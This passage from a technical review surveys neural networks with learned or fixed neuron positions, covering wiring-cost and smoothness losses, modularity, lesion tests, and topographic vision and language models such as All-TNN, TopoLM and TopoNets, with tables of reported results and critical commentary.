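Gradient descent can also learn the positions along with the weights. A wiring cost alone would then be useless, because training could keep lowering it by shrinking the whole layout. Halving every distance, for example, halves the cost without changing the network's function. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* predicts that all the neurons would end up near the centre, where the cost would no longer restrict which connections the network uses.

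Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) prevented this collapse in *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* by adding a second penalty that pushed neurons in the same layer apart. The penalty for each pair at distance r was proportional to e⁻ʳ, so it was strongest for the closest neurons. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with separate outputs for the two tasks, and applied the spatial penalties from the third hidden layer onward.

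After training, Wołczyk and colleagues started from the outputs and worked backwards, giving each neuron to the task with which it had the stronger connections. They then tested each group with the other group's neurons disabled:

| How the network saw the images | Ordinary network, before → after split | Spatial network, before → after split |
|---|---|---|
| A digit and a garment side by side | 92% → 80% | 92% → 92% |
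| A digit and a garment added together | 88% → 70% | 89% → 89% |
| One image at a time | 92% → 33% | 92% → 84% |

Each group could do its own task almost without the other, which is good evidence that the groups served different tasks. The output neurons could also move, and training moved the two tasks' outputs apart. Bullinaria and Bowers had to place the outputs of two tasks far enough apart themselves before modules appeared.

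The ordinary network had no sparsity penalty, so an L1 penalty might have produced much of the same separation. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried to split the networks without using knowledge of the tasks, first with a standard clustering method and then with activity statistics. Both failed completely, for example by giving all the outputs to one task, so a researcher who doesn't know which abilities to look for might miss these modules.

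### Letting positions set the weights

*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) went further and did not train the weights separately from the positions. The strength of each connection was 1 divided by its length, so moving two neurons closer together strengthened their connection. Each neuron that sent signals onward also had a trainable value that made its outgoing connections excitatory or inhibitory.

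Their main network classified handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 2,048 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. An ordinary network of this size has 1,628,170 parameters. The spatial network had 10,576, which included two coordinates per neuron, the biases, the inhibition values and two distances between layers.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy, spiking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, 2,048 hidden neurons | 10,576 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
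| Ordinary, 14 hidden neurons | 11,140 | 94.3% | 90.3% |
| Ordinary, 2,048 hidden neurons | 1,628,170 | 97.5% | 95.3% |

Except in the spiking version, a small ordinary network performed better with the same number of parameters. This is probably because, as Erb and colleagues explain, moving one neuron changes all its weights at once. If two inputs are very close to the same hidden neuron, they are also close to each other, so they must have similar connections to the rest of the layer. Letting the neurons move in more dimensions improved accuracy, up to about 16 dimensions, but ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters remained more accurate.

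The method reduces the number of parameters but not the number of connections. Every distance is finite, so each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the network still has about 1.6 million weights to compute. Removing 80% of them during training hardly changed accuracy. The learned layout doesn't reduce the wiring cost either. Each connection's length times its absolute weight is about 1, so the total cost is about 1.6 million wherever the neurons are. Long connections are weak in this network, but training doesn't discourage them.

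### Letting positions set the delays

Distance can also be useful to a network. In a brain, a signal takes longer to reach a distant neuron, and a delay can help a network compare sounds that occur at different times. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* describes spiking networks in which the delay between two neurons equals their distance. Training adjusts both the weights and the positions. For the horizontal coordinate xᵢ of neuron i, the gradient of the loss L is

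∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂dᵢⱼ + ∂L/∂dⱼᵢ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)/dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ and dⱼᵢ are the delays in the two directions. If a longer delay would reduce the loss, the two neurons move apart along the line between them, and each neuron follows the sum of these pushes. In a network of 128 neurons, learning every delay separately takes 16,384 parameters, while positions in a plane take 256.

On the spoken-digit task, these networks were about as accurate as networks that learned every delay. But networks with a single delay per neuron did at least as well with only 128 delay parameters, so the saving in parameters doesn't require geometry.

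Neurons that responded to similar sound frequencies tended to lie near each other, but the study doesn't establish what these clusters do. Some networks also had a distance penalty, which acted on the weights but not the positions, so it couldn't pull the neurons together. As this penalty grew stronger, the layouts expanded, probably because the few remaining connections had to provide longer delays. At the strongest setting, the layouts became very small again.

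*Spatial Spiking Neural Networks Enable Efficient and Robust Temporal Computation* (Landsmeer, Movahedin and colleagues, 2025) used the same principle and varied the number of dimensions. Accuracy usually peaked in two or three dimensions and reached 83.6% on the spoken digits with 300 recurrent neurons. A three-dimensional network could lose 90% of its weights during training without losing accuracy. It then matched a network that had freely learned delays and almost 18 times as many parameters.

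To find out why, Landsmeer and colleagues let connections take detours, so the delay between two neurons could be longer than the delay along a route through a third, which is impossible with straight lines. Accuracy didn't visibly change, so they attribute the benefit of low dimensions to having fewer parameters rather than to the rules of geometry. This control is hard to interpret if each connection had its own adjustable detour, because the detours would add parameters back.

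The two studies differ on whether learned positions produce local wiring. Landsmeer and colleagues removed the weakest connections and found that the remaining ones were hardly shorter than those removed. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, removing the longest connections did less damage to spatial networks than to networks with free delays, which suggests that the spatial networks relied more on short connections. The pruned spatial networks were also more modular. But when neurons lie in a plane, removing the longest connections leaves each neuron connected to its neighbours, and this local wiring raises Q regardless of what the neurons do.

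### Do the modules depend on the geometry?

One way to test the role of geometry is to shuffle the neurons' positions after training. This doesn't change the weights, so Q, the network's answers and the effects of lesions stay the same. Shuffling can show whether connected neurons, or neurons with similar activity, are closer together than expected by chance, but not whether training with other positions would have produced different modules.

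That requires training new networks with other positions, so that the weights can adapt. Either the layout must have a different shape, or some neurons must have fixed roles, like the visual regions that receive the input in the human networks. If the neurons start out interchangeable, reordering the points of a grid isn't enough.

Beyh and colleagues met this condition with their 1,000 retrained networks, but used them to test predictions of brain activity, not modules. To study connection structure, they compared the spatially embedded networks with the masked ones. Both developed local clusters and links between groups during training. This structure largely faded in the masked networks as they mastered the task, but remained in the spatially embedded ones. The penalty therefore seems to help preserve this structure, though a penalty based on rotated brain coordinates might do so equally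 well.

The mouse networks provide more direct evidence on modules. Shakiba and colleagues calculated Q from the strongest 10% of connections in every network, so differences in the number of connections can't explain the results. With measured coordinates and the communicability penalty, Q was about 0.4 to 0.5 whether the starting weights were random, functional or shuffled. With the same coordinates but the penalty used to match the real wiring instead, Q was much lower, even in the networks with functional starting weights, which remained about as accurate. Modularity in these networks therefore depends heavily on the form of the penalty, and a high Q can't be attributed to the mouse's anatomy.

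A stronger test would be to train networks on several layouts with the same average distance and the same fixed inputs and outputs. If silencing the modules removed the same abilities in every layout, the division into modules would probably come from the task. If the module boundaries followed the shape of the layout and the effects of silencing differed from layout to layout, the geometry would be the better explanation.

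## Vision models trained to have smooth maps

The penalties described so far act on connections, and any similarity between neighbouring neurons is a side effect. A second family of methods leaves connection length out of the loss and directly favours similar responses or similar weights in neighbouring neurons. Most of this work comes from neuroscientists who want a working model of the visual cortex.

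Researchers hope these models will reproduce two kinds of map found in the brain. In primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. The preferred angle changes gradually across the surface, and regions with different preferred angles meet at scattered points called pinwheels, like slices of a pie. In higher areas, neurons that respond most to faces cluster in patches, and other patches respond most to bodies, places or written words. *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) cites evidence that these patches depend on experience. Face patches do not form in young macaques that never see faces, and word patches do not form in people who never learn to read. A network that learns from images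 might therefore develop similar patches, provided that its neurons have positions and something makes neighbouring neurons respond similarly.

### Comparing similarity with distance

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, started from AlexNet, an image classifier, and gave every neuron in its first fully connected layer a random position on a flat sheet. Random positions do no harm there because the layer's neurons are interchangeable at the start of training. In the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, which contains the face patches, the responses of two neurons are less correlated the further apart they are. Lee and DiCarlo fitted a curve to recordings of this decline and penalised the network when the correlations between its own neurons departed from the curve.

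Lee and DiCarlo trained ten networks on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Face-selective neurons formed clusters, and the share of neurons that were face-selective fell with distance from a cluster's centre, much as it does in a macaque face patch. Lee and DiCarlo do not report the networks' accuracy and did not silence the clusters.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, extended the approach to almost every layer of a network and changed the loss to

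SL = 1 − Corr(r, D), with D = 1/(d + 1)

The list r contains the response correlation of every pair of neurons in a neighbourhood, and d contains the distances between the same pairs. Corr is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, so SL is 0 when similarity follows closeness perfectly and 2 when the relationship is exactly reversed. Half of SL is easier to read because it runs from 0 to 1.

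Suppose neurons A, B and C sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The correlation between their responses is 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C.

| Pair | Response correlation | D in the order A, B, C | D in the order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Corr(r, D) | | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Half of SL | | 0.00 | 0.80 |

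The order A, B, C is almost ideal because the only dissimilar pair is also the farthest apart. The calculation doesn't use the connections between the three neurons.

Neurons can't move during training, so if they sit in the order A, C, B, training can lower the loss only by changing how they respond. For example, the loss falls to zero if the correlation between A's and B's responses drops to 0.3 while C's correlation with each of them reaches 0.6.

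In 2020, Lee and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the loss, the average absolute difference between r and D. It is lowest when the correlations equal D, so the scale of the layout matters. If the three neurons sat at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, even the outer pair would need a correlation of 0.83. The newer loss would still be about zero for the order A, B, C with the original correlations. Margalit and colleagues found that, in layers with short distances, the earlier loss could reach its minimum only if correlations were pathologically high.

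### Fixing positions in a convolutional network

Margalit and colleagues used ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Such a network uses each filter, a small set of weights, at every location in the image. Changing one neuron's weights therefore also changes those of many other neurons across the sheet, and an adjustment that makes one spot smoother can make another rougher. Random positions would probably never allow a smooth map, so the researchers prepared the layout in advance:

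1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 without the spatial loss.
2. They placed each neuron on its layer's sheet according to the part of the image it sees.
3. They measured responses to striped patterns, swapped random pairs of neurons within a small neighbourhood, and undid any swap that raised the spatial loss. They tried 500 swaps in a neighbourhood and repeated this 10,000 times.
4. They froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again, now with the spatial loss.

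Unlike the swaps in brain-inspired modular training, these only prepare a layout on which smooth maps are possible.

Each layer's sheet has a realistic size. The sheet for the layer that stands in for V1 measures 13 square centimetres, the area of the human V1 region that handles the central seven degrees of vision. The training objective adds 0.25 × SL for each layer to the SimCLR task loss, which uses no labels. SimCLR trains the network to represent two altered copies of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently. To measure accuracy on ImageNet, the researchers froze the trained network and trained a simple classifier on its final outputs.

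The table compares these networks with others trained on the task alone. Ranges cover the five random starts, except in the human data. The brain's orientation measures come from macaques, and the other brain figures come from eight people.

| | Task alone | With spatial loss | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (median) | 48.5% | 43.9% | |
| Neurons with sharp orientation tuning | 35–50% | 20–31% | 45% |
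| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.28–0.39 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.68 |
| Pinwheel density | 0.2–0.8 | 2.0–2.3 | about 3.1 |
| Similarity to human category responses | 0.65–0.68 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Effective dimensionality (mean) | 27.8 | 13.2 | 16.7 |

The spatial loss made the orientation map about as smooth as the macaque's and produced many more pinwheels. It also left fewer neurons with sharp orientation tuning, which made the network less like the brain on that measure. Patches for faces, bodies, places and written characters appeared in the layer that stands in for higher visual cortex, and their number and size did not differ significantly from those in people. Face and body patches overlapped, as they do in people, but face and place patches were more separate than in the human brain. The network also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked.

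The agreement is partly a result of fitting, because Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 by comparing networks with brain data on these same kinds of measure. It is still meaningful because a single value suits several measures in two very different areas. When they assigned each model neuron to one small volume of human cortex, the match between the neurons' responses and the volumes' responses also peaked at 0.25. But the spatial loss made no difference in the more usual test, which predicts brain activity from weighted combinations of neurons.

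The spatial loss more than halved the network's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in its neurons' responses. This brings the network closer to the brain, but it also makes neurons duplicate each other more, which may be one reason for the lower accuracy.

Patches in this network can't be structural modules within a layer, because neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other. A face patch here is a compact group of neurons with similar responses. Silencing the patch would show whether it is also a functional module.

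Margalit and colleagues gave each layer a separate sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose vision, sound and language components share one sheet. Its loss is lower when nearby positions respond alike. A trainable projection maps each transformer layer's activity onto the sheet, so distances are defined even between positions that serve different senses.

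### Smoothing the weights instead

Sharing filters across the image is useful in engineering, but when one biological neuron's connections change, neurons elsewhere in the cortex don't receive a copy of that change. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN, in which every neuron has its own weights. The network has six layers of neurons arranged on flat sheets. Each neuron receives input from a small region of the layer below, and the list of its incoming weights is called its weight kernel. The training set was ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories that matter to people.

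The smoothness loss compares kernels instead of responses. In the 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues define it for each layer as the average over all neurons of

α × ½ [dist(w, w_right) + dist(w, w_below)]

where w is a neuron's kernel and the other two kernels belong to its neighbours on the sheet. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two kernels. The kernels (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a distance of 0.2. Between (1, 0) and (5, 0) the distance is 0, so a neuron can have weights five times as large as its neighbour's without raising this loss at all. A wiring cost would be five times higher for the larger weights.

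This loss is lowest when all the neurons in a layer have the same kernel up to scale, so only the task keeps the kernels different. Minimizing Margalit and colleagues' loss also requires distant neurons to differ more than close ones. *TopoNets* (2025) applies another smoothing loss to both vision and language models.

Lu and colleagues compared All-TNNs with a convolutional network and with an otherwise identical network at α = 0, training five of each. The silencing columns give the accuracy after they silenced the quarter of neurons in the regions where orientation preferences varied either most or least. The energy measure is the sum of activity before and after each neuron's fixed function, and doesn't account for connection length.

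| Network | Accuracy | Most varied quarter silenced | Least varied quarter silenced | Energy use (α = 0 is 1) | Match to human accuracy maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | | | 10.4 | 0.096 |
| Own weights, α = 0 | 36.9% | 32.1% | 25.7% | 1 | 0.235 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 0.95 | 0.292 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 10.2% | 29.1% | 0.64 | 0.306 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 10.1% | 24.5% | 0.37 | 0.333 |

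Giving up shared filters lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Adding the smoothness loss at α = 10 lowered it by only another 0.9 points.

All-TNNs developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels in the first layer, and clusters for faces, tools and scenes in the last. Without the smoothness loss (α = 0), neurons with different preferences were scattered like salt and pepper. The networks differed only in this loss, so it must have produced the maps. The maps appeared within the first few passes through the training data, and later training mostly refined them.

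The standard All-TNNs learned from labels and formed category clusters, and All-TNNs trained with SimCLR had broadly similar maps. Margalit and colleagues' network, by contrast, formed no category patches when they trained it on labelled categories instead of SimCLR, with the same spatial weight. They concluded that learning without labels was critical, but this may be specific to their architecture or to the strength of their spatial loss.

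The All-TNN's layout also depended on where useful information appeared in the images. Preferences were most varied in the centre of the sheet, where the subject of a photograph usually appears, and more uniform toward the edges. When Lu and colleagues shifted every training image 30 pixels toward the bottom right, the varied region shifted too.

Thirty human participants saw objects from 16 categories for 40 milliseconds each, at one of 25 places on a screen. This gave a map for each category of where people recognised it best. The last column of the table shows how closely each network's maps correlated with the human ones. Going from the convolutional network to the All-TNN at α = 10 raised the correlation by 0.21, and two thirds of that gain came from giving neurons their own weights. Smoothness contributed more on a stricter test, which compared only how the maps differed between categories.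 The convolutional network scored 0.020, the network at α = 0 scored 0.081, and the All-TNN at α = 10 scored 0.185.

All these scores are far below the limits set by the consistency of the human data (0.87 on the first test and 0.67 on the second). Margalit and colleagues' networks scored only 0.085 with labels and −0.077 without on the first test. These scores are weak evidence about their maps, because a network with shared filters detects the same features at every location and has few ways to favour one.

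Smoothness may have practical benefits beyond resemblance to the brain. All-TNNs used less energy than the network at α = 0, and *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that a topographic penalty makes convolutional networks more robust. Smoothness did not improve accuracy in either of the direct comparisons above.

### Face, object and scene areas from a wiring cost

Blauch and colleagues object that the response-similarity loss imposes a map by fitting measured responses, whereas an explanation should derive the map from constraints on connections. The objection has some force because Lee and DiCarlo's loss already includes the decline in response similarity with distance seen in macaques, so reproducing that decline can't count as a discovery. Once face-selective neurons exist and respond alike, any loss that puts similar neurons together will also tend to cluster them. The number and size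 of the patches, and the closeness of face patches to body patches, are better evidence because they aren't built into the loss.

Blauch and colleagues went back to penalising connections, with a formula adapted from Jacobs and Jordan's work of 1992:

wiring cost = Σ D² × W²/(1 + W²)

D is the length of a connection and W is its weight. The second factor is about 0.01 for a weight of 0.1, 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 10. The penalty on a very strong connection is therefore about its squared length, regardless of its exact weight, much like the penalty in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks.

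Blauch and colleagues' model has three areas in sequence, which stand for successive parts of the inferotemporal cortex. Each area has recurrent connections and is a 32 × 32 grid with one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron at every point, so the three areas have 6,144 neurons in total. ResNet-50, which has no spatial penalty, does the earlier visual processing. Blauch and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 on faces, objects and scenes, then trained the three areas on 150,000 images from 100 categories of each kind.

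The model correctly identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Networks with a large wiring penalty performed about as well as networks with unconstrained connections. Each area developed zones that preferred faces, objects or scenes, and the zones lined up from one area to the next. Response similarity between units also declined smoothly with distance, as in macaques, although the loss contains no term for responses. Like Margalit and colleagues' network, the model required some tuning. Blauch and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the most topography.

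The wiring cost produced substantial topography only when Blauch and colleagues also restricted the signs of the connections, most effectively by allowing only excitatory connections between areas. This may be because the formula ignores the sign of a weight. If two neighbours rely on the same nearby input, one with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, their connections have the same cost but the neurons respond in opposite ways. If every weight between areas has to be positive, neighbours that share inputs tend to respond alike.

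The zones appeared in different places each time Blauch and colleagues trained the model, whereas human face and scene areas have consistent locations. In *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025) added a wiring cost for connections from an earlier layer laid out like the visual field, and showed the network scenes at larger sizes than faces, since scenes fill more of our view. Face and scene zones then settled at opposite ends of the sheet from every random start. Without the extra cost, the zones still formed, but their locations varied. This fits what we saw with measured brain coordinates, where positions mattered beyond the shape of the layout only if some neurons had fixed roles.

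### Silencing and stimulating the patches

Blauch and colleagues ran the most direct lesion test of a patch. They silenced a circle containing 20% of the neurons in the last area, centred where the preference for faces was strongest, and then did the same for objects and scenes. After each lesion, they measured recognition of all three kinds of image. Each lesion most impaired recognition of the kind that the patch preferred, but it also caused smaller, statistically significant losses for the other two.

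To test whether circular lesions impaired other abilities because they fit irregular patches poorly and caught neurons from neighbouring patches, Blauch and colleagues silenced the 20% of neurons that most preferred faces, wherever they were. The other abilities still suffered. The size of the lesion doesn't explain this either. If the three abilities divided the area equally, each would have a third of the neurons, and 20% would fit inside one module.

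Blauch and colleagues also tried to predict an image's category from the activity of the roughly 100 neurons nearest to each point on the sheet. Every group carried some information about all three kinds of image, which suggests that the categories share representations. They conclude that the organisation is highly specialised but not strictly modular. A face patch in this model is a good place to start for someone who wants to delete an ability cleanly, but removing it would also damage other abilities.

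It is less clear how much of the specialisation comes from the wiring cost. Margalit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on both faces and objects became specialised without any spatial penalty. Measuring the penalty's contribution would require silencing the most face-selective neurons in an otherwise identical network trained without the penalty.

Lu and colleagues chose which neurons to lesion in All-TNNs by the variety of preferences around them, not by category. At α = 10, silencing the most uniform quarter cut accuracy from 36% to 29%, while silencing the most varied quarter cut it to 10%. They call the first drop small, though it is about a fifth of the network's accuracy. The large difference between the two lesions suggests that neurons in smooth regions partly duplicate each other. So a smoothness loss can produce redundancy as well as specialised groups,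 and a small drop in accuracy after a lesion doesn't prove that the silenced neurons had a separate function. In their preprint, Lu and colleagues suggested silencing the face-selective neurons to model brain damage, but they don't report that test.

The layout matters when an intervention affects a whole neighbourhood of neurons, as current from an electrode does. An ordinary network could not simulate the current's spread, because its neurons have no positions relative to one another. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with Margalit and colleagues' loss and matched places on its sheet to electrode sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The matching used the monkeys' responses to 4,000 computer-generated images, recorded two to four days before each stimulation session. Stimulation guided by the model changed the monkeys' visual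 behaviour.

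## Language models trained to have smooth maps

Vision researchers could compare their models with well-studied maps, such as orientation maps and face patches. Neuroscientists know less about how the brain lays out language, and text has no equivalent of the visual field, where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. Transformer language models also apply the same weights to every word. If such a model develops a map, the layout has to come from the positions researchers assign to its units and from whatever makes neighbouring units alike during training.

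### Where to put a map in a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. This list, called the residual stream, is the running total that complicated swapping in brain-inspired modular training. Each block updates the list in two steps. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps read the list, compute a new list of the same length and add it to the old one, entry by entry.

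Researchers can place an MLP's hidden neurons anywhere on a sheet because those neurons are interchangeable, but the outputs added to the residual stream must follow the same order in every layer.

The stream also makes it unclear which layers are neighbours. In a plain feedforward network, each layer receives input only from the one before. In a transformer, the last block receives the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs, so the first block feeds into it as directly as the second-to-last does. Connections between layers therefore have no obvious length.

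### TopoLM: a separate map for every layer

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) places the output of each attention layer and each MLP on its own sheet, just before that output joins the stream. The model has 12 blocks and therefore 24 sheets. Each sheet is a 28 × 28 grid, with one position for each of the 784 entries in the stream.

The spatial loss is half of Margalit and colleagues' response-similarity loss, so it runs from 0 to 1 for each sheet. Training minimises the error in predicting the next token plus 2.5 times the sum of the 24 spatial losses. Smaller multipliers did not produce clear maps, and larger ones made the model's predictions worse. To save computation, each training step uses five random neighbourhoods per sheet, each extending five positions from its centre in every direction. A complete neighbourhood has 121 positions and 7,260 pairs, compared with 306,936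 pairs on the whole sheet.

A layer can achieve a low spatial loss by copying an earlier layer's map instead of learning its own. If the first attention layer adds a smooth pattern to the stream, every later layer can read that pattern and output a copy. The copy is just as smooth if each entry has the same position on every sheet. When Rathi and colleagues trained a model with this arrangement, the same pattern of noun and verb clusters spread through the whole network.

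To prevent this, they shuffled the positions separately for each sheet. Two entries that are neighbours on one sheet may then be at opposite edges of the next, so a copied pattern is no longer smooth and each layer has to form a new map. But the shuffling also stops a patch from continuing from one layer to the next, as the face and scene zones did in Blauch and colleagues' vision model. Rathi and colleagues note that the shuffling also limits simulations of brain stimulation, because the simulated current cannot spread beyond one sheet.

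The researchers trained TopoLM and a control without the spatial loss on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. TopoLM's spatial losses added up to 0.108, an average of 0.0045 per sheet. That average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between similarity and closeness within the neighbourhoods, so the maps were about as smooth as this loss can make them.

| Measure | TopoLM | Control |
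|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| BLiMP, grammar | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE, language understanding | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score, prediction of brain activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |

TopoLM did worse than the control on perplexity and BLiMP, so Rathi and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the maps cause virtually no loss of performance. Perplexity, the exponential of the validation loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. It was 21.6 for TopoLM and 19.4 for the control, or about 11.5% higher. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50. TopoLM's margin over guessing was about a fifth smaller than the control's. The difference on Brain-Score was not significant. TopoLM did better on GLUE. Rathi and colleagues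 suggest that the spatial loss may reduce overfitting, but with one model of each kind, the gain could also be chance.

### Noun and verb clusters

Brain imaging studies have found areas of cortex that respond more to verbs and others that respond more to nouns. To look for similar clusters, Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM the words from one of these studies and calculated how strongly each position preferred verbs or nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I:

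I = (N/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of positions, xᵢ is the preference at position i, and x̄ is the average preference. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if positions i and j are adjacent, including diagonally, and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of these weights. For four neurons in a row with preferences 1, 1, −1 and −1, I is 1/3. If the preferences alternate, I is −1. Random arrangements on a large sheet score close to 0.

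An fMRI measurement pools the activity of many neurons. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues also blurred the model's activity across each sheet before calculating preferences.

| Noun and verb clustering | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Human cortex (fMRI, 22 people) | | 0.96 |

TopoLM's blurred score is much closer to the human score, but blurring alone raised the control's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so the unblurred scores are better evidence that training produced the clusters.

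A second, more informative test used words from an earlier study of 18 people. In that study, nouns and verbs produced different responses when the words were concrete, such as "goose" and "knit", but not when they were abstract, such as "clue" and "heal". TopoLM's clustering score was 0.80 for the concrete words and 0.23 for the abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the control. The spatial loss favours similar responses in neighbouring units whatever the text, so it does not directly explain the difference between concrete and abstract words.

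Rathi and colleagues also looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network, the set of areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They found several clusters in TopoLM with this preference, most of which responded to different kinds of text in similar ways, as the human language areas do. Unlike the human areas, however, TopoLM's clusters did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The control also failed to match the brain in this respect, so the spatial loss is probably not the cause of the mismatch.

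Rathi and colleagues identified all of these clusters by comparing responses to two kinds of text. They did not silence any of the clusters, so we don't know whether the model needs its verb clusters to handle verbs.

### TopoNets: comparing weights with a blurred copy

*TopoNets* places its language models' maps in the first layer of each MLP because earlier work suggested that MLPs store much of a model's knowledge. This also avoids the problem of copied patterns, since these hidden neurons do not add their activity directly to the residual stream.

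The neurons of each layer form a sheet that is as close to square as possible. Every neuron has one weight for each input, so each input has its own map, showing its weights to all the neurons on the sheet. During training, the program shrinks each map to a third of its height and width and enlarges it again, which blurs it. The topographic loss is

−(average cosine similarity between each map and its blurred copy)

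and training minimises the task loss plus τ times this loss.

As a small example, we can shrink a grid of two rows and four columns by a factor of two instead of three. We replace each 2 × 2 block with its average, then copy the average back to all four places.

| Arrangement | Top row | Bottom row | Blurred copy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 3, 3, −1, −1 | unchanged | 1 |
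| Mixed | 3, −1, −1, 3 | −1, 3, 3, −1 | 1 everywhere | 0.45 |

Both grids contain the same eight weights, but the loss is −1 for the first and −0.45 for the second. The loss would also be −1 if all eight weights were equal, so, as with Lu and colleagues' smoothness loss, only the task keeps the neurons different from one another. Unlike that loss, this one also rises when a neuron's weights are much larger than its neighbours'.

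The calculation uses only the network's weights, not its responses to text or images. In preliminary tests, it added 1–2% overhead to training.

### How strong the smoothing can be

*TopoNets* trained ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to classify ImageNet photographs. Applying the loss to all 19 convolutional layers in the blocks of ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by 7%. Applying it only in the eight places where Margalit and colleagues had used their own loss reduced accuracy by 3%. At τ = 50, the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 25%.

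These networks developed clusters for faces, bodies and scenes, with the face and body clusters close together. At τ = 10, ResNet-18 predicted brain activity better than Margalit and colleagues' network in all four visual areas tested. The two networks also had different training objectives, so this comparison does not show that topography improved the predictions. In inferior temporal cortex, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored slightly higher than the topographic one (0.595 against 0.572).

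The researchers trained GPT-Neo-125M on Wikipedia at four values of τ from 1 to 50. They also trained NanoGPT, a model of about the same size, on 10 billion tokens of web text at three values from 0.5 to 50. GPT-Neo's BLiMP scores stayed close to those of an ordinary version, while NanoGPT's fell slightly as τ rose. NanoGPT's loss of accuracy did not grow when the training data increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. GPT-Neo's perplexity on other web text increased at higher values of τ, so perplexity may be a more sensitive measure than BLiMP.

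### Fewer dimensions and fewer parameters

Margalit and colleagues' spatial loss had more than halved their network's effective dimensionality, which is calculated as

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of one independent pattern. Four patterns with equal variance give 4. Four with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.9.

In *TopoNets*, smoother models had lower effective dimensionality, with correlations of −0.85 in vision and −0.96 in language. Dimensionality had no significant correlation with performance, and the researchers conclude that topography drives the lower dimensionality. The relationship partly follows from how they score smoothness, because the score rises when nearby neurons respond alike, and similar responses mean fewer independent patterns. GPT-Neo was an exception at τ = 1, where its dimensionality was higher than with no topographic loss.

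In the first of two efficiency tests, the researchers set up to 80% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest. Performance fell less in the topographic ResNets and GPT-Neo models than in ordinary ones. The researchers call this lesioning, but it removes small weights wherever they are, so it can't show what any particular cluster does.

They then shrank the sheets by computing only about one in five of the hidden neurons in GPT-Neo's MLPs and spreading each result over its neighbourhood. This removed 80% of the weights in those layers and reduced the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. Performance held up well, especially at high τ. The method failed completely on convolutional networks.

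This resilience follows fairly directly from the training loss, which makes each map resemble its blurred copy. Shrinking the sheet replaces the map with something close to that copy. The saving may still be useful, but comparing the shrunken model with an ordinary 102-million-parameter model trained from scratch would be a harder test.

GPT-Neo's neurons also clustered by how much text they take into account. The researchers swapped words in the input and measured how the effect on each neuron changed with distance from the swapped word. Some clusters contained neurons with short windows of a few words, others contained neurons with longer windows, and a third kind fitted neither description. Because this method changes the text and not the neurons, it shows what the neurons respond to but not what the model uses them for.

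### Topoformer: locality inside attention

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) produced maps by changing the attention calculation, without adding anything to the loss. It first appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2024, before TopoLM.

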